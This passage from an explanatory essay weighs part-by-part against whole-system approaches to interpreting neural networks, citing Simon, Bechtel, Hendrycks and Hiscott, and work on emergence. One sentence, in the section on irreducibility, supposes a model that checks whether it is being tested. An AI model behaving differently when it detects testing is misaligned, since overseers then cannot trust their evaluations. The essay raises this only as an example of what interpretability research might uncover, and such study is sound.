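where L₀ is an estimate of the loss that would remain however large the model and however long its training. After this rescaling, the curves for models of different sizes were nearly identical. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the rescaled curves of different models differed less, for much of training, than the original curves of repeated runs of one model. This is possible because dividing each curve by its own final value cancels some of the chance variation that affected the whole run.

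Qiu and colleagues' explanation starts from a common scaling law. With a constant learning rate, the loss is roughly

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

in suitable units, where t is the amount of data so far, p is the number of weights, and μ and ν are constants. Making the best use of computing power keeps the last two terms in a fixed proportion at the end of training. If μ and ν are both 0.5, the two terms end up equal. A quarter of the way through training, the data term is twice its final value and the size term is already at its final value. The loss above L₀ is therefore 1.5 times its final value in a model of any size.

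This explanation held for images, chess and an artificial regression task, and *Abra* (2026) found the same collapse in image generators with a different kind of loss. So at least one account of training applies to more than one kind of data. However, it assumes the scaling law without explaining why the loss follows it.

The regularity also depends partly on the developers' choices. When Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate for networks of different widths instead of adjusting it for each width, the curves no longer matched, even at sizes where the final losses were nearly the same.

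A network's loss curve can be regular even when its final weights are sensitive to small changes at the start of training. With r = 4, predicting the logistic map fifty steps ahead requires an extremely precise starting value, but from almost any start the map spends about 20 per cent of its steps below 0.1. Similarly, a developer may be able to predict a model's loss without knowing which solution it will reach. Han and colleagues found similar patterns of modules in different model families, so some of the internal organisation is regular too. But a loss curve is a very coarse summary, and two models with the same loss can answer many questions differently.

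### Is the difficulty irreducible?

Stein and Raidl argue that removing or damping the three properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. They conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, and that the search for ways to reduce it "might be a pipe dream" unless developers build interpretable systems from the start.

That conclusion does not follow, because a property can remain while people come to understand it. The logistic map itself is a counterexample. With r = 4 it has an exact solution,

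xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ), where sin²θ = x₀

Each step doubles the angle and any error in it, so after ten steps the error is 1,024 times as large. The formula fully explains this sensitivity but does not reduce it.

Sensitivity also varies in degree. Kwok and colleagues made training more stable by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and by using a wider, shallower network, although the two together did not eliminate the barriers. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, small networks trained most efficiently close to the learning rate at which every starting point became sensitive. Fast learning may therefore require some sensitivity, but this does not show that all learning does.

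Stein and Raidl also deny that learning is opaque because of cognitive limitations. This is hard to reconcile with their use of pragmatic understanding, which depends on what a scientist can foresee without exact calculation. On Humphreys's definition, opacity is always relative to someone. To show that learning is essentially opaque, they would have to show that no human could ever acquire the missing knowledge, but their evidence is about what researchers find difficult now.

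Faries and Raja, in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, argue instead that networks seem opaque because researchers lack a suitable theory, not because of anything intrinsic to the networks. They are writing about networks as models of the brain and recommend borrowing ideas about information from ecological psychology. Their diagnosis also fits the edge of stability, which was puzzling until Cohen and colleagues found equations for the average path of the weights. Stein and Raidl consider coarse-graining promising, which is hard to reconcile with their pessimism. Other puzzling features of training may still lack a simple theory.

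Some details, such as which of many equally good solutions a network reaches, will probably remain unpredictable without running the training. Often this matters as little as which unit does which job. It matters more to someone who relies on a network's answer in a particular case, because equally accurate networks may give different answers.

### Discovery without understanding

Scientists can still make good use of networks that nobody understands. The philosopher Eamon Duede defends this view by distinguishing the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which evidence supports it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream and test it in the laboratory without explaining the dream. Duede argues that an opaque network can similarly supply ideas that researchers then test. Astronomers, for example, have used a neural network to pick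 out candidate pulsars, and further observations confirmed four new ones.

*Digging deeper with deep learning?* discusses Emily Sullivan's argument that a model need not be simple or transparent to help scientists understand a phenomenon.

Duede's reply works best when there is an independent check. Astronomers can point a telescope at a suspected pulsar, whatever made them suspect it. A developer who wants to know how a planned model will answer a particular question has no such check before training it. Smaller models can help predict the planned model's average loss, but they are much less reliable for predicting its answer to that question.

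## Should networks be studied from the parts up or from the whole down?

Researchers can try to explain a trained network by working out what each part does, or by looking for patterns in the whole and ignoring most of the parts, as people who see networks as complex systems often recommend. Neither approach works well alone. A description of every part can be too long to use, and a pattern in the whole may play no role in producing the network's behaviour. Researchers can usually find out whether it does only by intervening inside the network.

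### Systems that come apart

Taking a system apart works best when the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called such systems nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through summary quantities, such as averages.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, and each cubicle shares a wall with one in the other room. The cubicles start at 30 and 10 degrees in the first room and at 18 and 6 in the second, so the rooms average 20 and 12. A cubicle's temperature changes by 1 degree an hour for each degree of difference across the partition, and by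 0.01 degrees an hour for each degree of difference across the wall. After t hours, the difference within the first room is about 20e^(−2t), and the difference between the rooms' averages is 8e^(−0.02t).

| Time | Difference between the first room's cubicles | Difference between the rooms' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 8 |
| 3 hours | 0.05 | 7.5 |
| 100 hours | less than 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 10 days | less than 0.01 | 0.07 |

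After three hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict all later temperatures. If the wall let through as much heat as the partitions, both differences would shrink at the same rate. By the time the temperature was even within each room, it would be even across the whole building, and dividing the building into rooms would explain nothing.

Language models fit this picture only partly. The modules that Han and colleagues found were small specialised groups among many shared units, and the residual stream connects each layer to all later ones. Simon found a similar complication in economics. Most prices depend on only a few others, but consumption is strongly linked to nearly every industry, so he had to treat it as a special case.

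Simon also gave a reason to expect nearly decomposable systems in nature. In his example, two watchmakers make watches with 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls to pieces at every interruption. If there is a one in a hundred chance of interruption each time a part is added, the second takes about 4,000 times as long. For the same reason, he argued, systems made of stable subassemblies evolve much faster.

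The argument applies poorly to neural networks, because a half-trained network keeps what it has learned when training pauses. It is therefore no reason to expect training to reach a tidy solution more easily than a tangled one. Simon warned that complex systems without a hierarchy of parts might largely "escape our observation and our understanding".

### When the parts do not separate

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson examine how biologists take systems apart. Decomposition divides what a system does into smaller tasks, and localisation assigns those tasks to particular components. In *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997), Bechtel illustrates the usual course of such research with the study of language in the brain. Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to a single area in 1861, and in 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and placed them in different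 areas. Researchers who follow this path often later find that the components, while still having different tasks, continually adjust one another through feedback.

A densely connected network can still have a division of labour. Bechtel cites a model of the macaque's visual system with 32 regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of all those possible. Different regions specialise in colour, shape and movement. He also describes a 1991 experiment in which a set of small networks learned to divide two tasks, identifying a letter and locating it, without anyone assigning them.

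The last part of *Discovering Complexity* discusses highly interconnected networks, including connectionist ones, in which the components may have no recognisable tasks of their own. The explanation then has to come from the interactions among many simple components. In a Hopfield network, for example, the rule for updating units and the fall in energy explain how the network recalls a pattern, even though no unit has the task of remembering that pattern. An explanation can therefore start from the parts without assigning a task to each one.

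Some philosophers conclude that we must often explain complex systems without decomposing them into parts. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that neuroscience already contains such explanations. Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, replies that such arguments refute only "atomism", the assumption that a part has a fixed function describable with little reference to the rest of the system. A part may have a definite function in each context even if that function changes from one context to another.

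Burnston's reply suits polysemantic units, which might play one role when the network processes a travel guide and another when it processes a software manual. But the reply helps only if there are few enough contexts to list. If a unit's role changed with almost every sentence, a table of its roles would be no simpler than the network.

Damage experiments can suggest separate pathways where there are none. Psychologists speak of a double dissociation when, for example, one injury impairs reading unfamiliar words but spares familiar ones, and another injury does the reverse. Bechtel points out that researchers have produced the same pattern in a single connectionist network, so it shows only that different parts contribute differently. The same caution applies to modules that researchers find by ablation in language models.

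### The case for starting from the whole

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should study AI models as meteorologists study the weather, without following each molecule. They criticise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network by finding the units and circuits responsible for particular tasks.

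They note that the weights of a large model take up terabytes, whereas an explanation someone can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. If such a short text captured everything the model does, they argue, a far simpler model would probably have been enough. A summary that leaves out unusual cases is also of little use for safety, because failures often happen in those cases.

This is a good reason not to expect a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but a single behaviour may still have a short explanation. The point about unusual cases also applies to the high-level patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, because these patterns leave out even more detail.

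They also point to the field's record. A 2020 study found that one method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave nearly the same pictures after researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Those components explained less of the model's performance when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse dictionaries a lower priority after the dictionaries did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

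Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many units. They can, for instance, identify a pattern associated with honesty and then strengthen it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using the method to make models more honest and harder to attack, so they are judging a rival to their own approach. Still, the steering results described earlier partly support them, because adding a simple average difference between activations worked better than using a dictionary.

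They also point out that models often keep much of their overall behaviour after losing entire layers, and infer that components matter less than their organisation. This is true of many components but not all. Silencing three neurons ruined Qwen2.5-72B, and researchers would not have learned this from the model's ordinary behaviour.

### Systems that one can only run

A more sweeping argument is that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. No simplified model can skip the intermediate steps and still get the right result. The 2022 essay *The limited upside of interpretability* applies this idea to AI.

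Astronomers can calculate where the earth will be in millions of years without simulating every moment until then. Ecologists often have no such shortcut. They may be unable to predict which tree will fill a gap in a forest, but can sometimes predict the overall mix of species. The essay argues that advanced AI agents will resemble the forest, so studying their circuits will not reveal what they will do in a new environment. Only coarse models, such as those of game theory, could then give reliable predictions, and those predictions would be limited in scope. It cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate the brain from individual neurons upwards, which almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted.

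The essay supports its claim about AI by analogy with biology and does not prove that any network is irreducible. Like Stein and Raidl's suggestion that some opacity is permanent, it is too quick to treat a present difficulty as a lasting limit. Running a network is also a poor substitute for understanding it. One run shows the network's answer to one prompt, but developers want to know about the prompts that nobody has tried, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens.

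A reader who replied to the essay made the more important point that detailed knowledge can support broad predictions. Nobody can predict every move of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, without running it. But someone who understood roughly how it searches for moves and evaluates positions could predict that it would usually win. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model checks whether it is being tested but still be unable to predict its exact words.

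### Taking a network apart

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree that complex networks are more like organisms than ordinary machines, but draw the opposite conclusion. Biologists do take organisms apart, by combining many methods and checking the results against one another. Kästner and Crook think that applying individual explanation tools to individual problems misses how a network works as a whole.

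Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 weights. Chris Olah and colleagues investigated it in four steps:

1. They generated images that strongly activated each unit and grouped the units by what they seemed to detect.
2. They followed the connections back from the curve detectors to find out which earlier units fed them.
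3. They showed the detectors photographs and artificial curves, to rule out that the units recognised only particular curved objects.
4. They wrote a new set of weights by hand to carry out the algorithm they thought they had found, and compared its responses with the original's.

The hand-written circuit's responses were very similar to the original's. The algorithm takes only a few sentences to describe. Simple filters combine into lines and early curves, which then combine into full curves. But the hand-written circuit had the same structure as the original, so a short explanation of a network does not imply that a much smaller network could do the same work.

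Understanding a network's parts can also explain failures that ordinary testing might miss. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, the image model CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlighted the label would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict.

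Curve detection is only a small part of what an image classifier does, and large language models are much harder to analyse part by part. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell quote Anthropic researchers who traced a language model's computations that year and concluded that describing them faithfully apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". The dictionary for the 18-layer model mentioned earlier left more than a third of the input's influence unexplained.

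Gurnee and colleagues' 2026 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 has similar strengths and gaps. When they swapped an unspoken concept such as "spider" for another, the model did not give the expected answer to 30 per cent of their two-step questions. They also could not follow the first addition in their arithmetic example.

That work moved from the whole to the parts. The researchers started with an ability of the entire model, putting concepts into words, and used it to find directions in the activations that they could change. Kästner and Crook also count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability. Their criterion is whether researchers systematically combine methods to find out how a network is organised. On this view, much of the dispute with Hendrycks and Hiscott is about where to begin.

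### What should count as emergence?

People who favour studying wholes often call a network's abilities emergent. In research on language models, the word usually refers to an ability that appears suddenly as models grow. In one series of models, accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1 per cent with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a surprising jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They say emergence requires at least a coarse-graining, which is a description with fewer variables that still predicts what the system will do.

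Gas pressure meets this requirement. A molecule of mass m that bounces at speed v between two walls a distance ℓ apart hits each wall once every 2ℓ/v seconds. Each hit gives the wall a push of 2mv, so the average force is mv²/ℓ. Adding up N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure,

P = N m ⟨v²⟩ / V

where V is the volume and ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed towards the wall. Four molecules with speeds of 1, 3, 5 and 7 produce the same pressure as four with speeds of 1, 1, 1 and 9, or 3, 5, 5 and 5, because the squares add up to 84 each time. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so the random differences between them almost completely average out.

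A plain average works less well for a network because its units are not interchangeable. Two identical molecules can swap speeds without affecting the pressure, but if two units swap activations, the output usually changes, because different weights carry the values forward. A summary variable therefore has to give the units different weights. Suppose three units affect later layers only through the sum

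s = 2a₁ + a₂ − a₃

which might represent whether the subject of a sentence is plural.

| Activations of the three units | Plain average | s |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 0, 3, 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | −1 |

The first three patterns have the same effect on the output even though their averages differ. The first and last have the same average but different effects. Anyone who knows s can predict the output without knowing the three activations.

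In a real network, such a variable nearly always leaves something out. Researchers can estimate how much by changing everything except the variable. Gurnee and colleagues came close to this in their experiments on the J-space. When they changed a concept only outside the J-space, the item the model named seldom changed, but its answers to two-step questions changed more often. The J-space is therefore a better summary for the naming task than for two-step questions.

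Krakauer and colleagues discuss a transformer that learned the board game Othello only from lists of legal moves. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. The legal next moves in Othello depend only on the current position and whose turn it is, so the board could replace the whole list of earlier moves. Krakauer and colleagues consider this a possible case of emergence but not an established one. They judged the evidence that the network relied on the representation to choose moves to be weak, and another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb.

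They are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on image networks. As these networks grow, their error on new examples can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again. Guth and Ménard found that the statistical pattern of the weights changed from an exponential to a power law at the peak, which suggests that the network had reorganised itself.

A network also differs from a gas because training adjusts each weight individually to fit complicated data. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-in" emergence and contrast it with the "knowledge-out" emergence of a gas, where simple, nearly identical parts produce order. If training did nothing more than copy every regularity in the data into the weights, the network might have no shorter description. Some of the best candidates for coarse-graining, such as Cohen and colleagues' central flow, describe training rather than the finished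 network.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues for the stronger claim that language models have genuinely emergent abilities which nobody can derive from the activity of single neurons. Part of the evidence is a study in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ affected training as much as replacing all the starting weights. This shows that it is hard to foresee which network training will produce, but not that a finished network has a higher level of description with laws of its own. A computer derives the model's output from its neurons every time it runs the model, so the limit is on what people can work out and understand.

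### Emergence as shared information

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a different requirement. They hold that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about a relevant outcome, which no single part provides on its own. For two parts, they split the total into four amounts:

information from both parts = redundant + unique to part 1 + unique to part 2 + synergistic

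They also describe a simpler score for a summary variable V of the whole system:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part k now; V later)

Here I is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another, and the sum runs over all the parts. A positive score means the whole predicts its own future better than the parts do, even with their separate contributions added together.

Suppose V records whether exactly one of two units is on, and V stays the same while the units change at random. V then gives 1 bit of information about its own future and each unit alone gives none, so Ψ is 1. If both units copy V, each gives 1 bit about V's future and Ψ is −1.

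The score works poorly for gas pressure, the standard example of coarse-graining. Imagine a gas of 100 molecules that is equally likely to be hot or cold and never changes temperature. At any moment, each molecule is fast with a probability of 0.75 if the gas is hot and 0.25 if it is cold. Knowing whether most of the molecules are fast reveals the temperature almost perfectly, which provides about 1 bit of information. Knowing whether a single molecule is fast provides about 0.19 bits. The sum over all 100 molecules is about 19 bits because it counts the same information repeatedly, so Ψ is about 1 − 19 = −18.

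Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that redundancy can push the score below zero even when there is synergy, so only a positive result is informative. In their stricter test, they check whether the summary gives information about the future that the individual parts do not. The gas would pass if one compared the summary with single molecules, but the test requires detailed statistics for all the parts, which are hard to obtain for a large network. The full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more parts, so researchers who study language models usually compare components in pairs. The results also depend on what they count as a part, which outcome they choose, how far ahead they look and how they define redundancy.

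Synergy alone does not make a system easier to understand. A table that assigns a random answer to every combination of ten on/off inputs is highly synergistic, since one needs nearly all the inputs to know anything about the answer. But the table has no description much shorter than its 1,024 entries. Krakauer and colleagues' requirement is therefore closer to what one needs to explain a network. Information decomposition is more useful for checking whether an ability depends on several components working together.

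### What has the complex-systems view predicted?

So far, the clearest successes have come from particular mathematical models borrowed from physics. For example, calculations of how signals spread through random networks have helped researchers train very deep networks and predict which starting weights would work. These results did not depend on the general idea that networks are self-organising or emergent. Researchers have mostly used those terms to describe effects that were already known. The claim that ordinary training brings networks to a critical point has found little support.

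Riedl and Rosas make some testable predictions. They expect a network to rely mainly on redundant information while it memorises its training examples, then shift abruptly to synergistic information when it groks. A 2024 study by Clauw and colleagues partly supports this. Riedl and Rosas also predict that discouraging interactions among many variables would delay generalisation but not impair memorisation. Ordinary learning theory already explains why patterns that depend on many inputs at once are slow to learn, so confirming these predictions would extend that theory more than overturn it.

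Language models can pass difficult exams and still fail simple puzzles. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, a model may recommend walking because the distance is short. The right answer requires combining the distance with the fact that the car has to be there. Riedl and Rosas conjecture that the need to combine separate facts predicts a model's failures better than how hard people find a question. To test this fairly, researchers would have to measure that need before seeing which questions the model got wrong.

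Language models do worse when a user spreads instructions over several messages, even though all the messages remain available, and most of the decline appears with just two messages. Riedl and Rosas's most distinctive prediction is that the decline will be larger for tasks that require combining the messages and absent when the messages largely repeat the same information. Forgetting alone would not obviously produce that difference. An experiment could test the prediction by keeping the length and number of messages the same and varying only how much the model has to combine.
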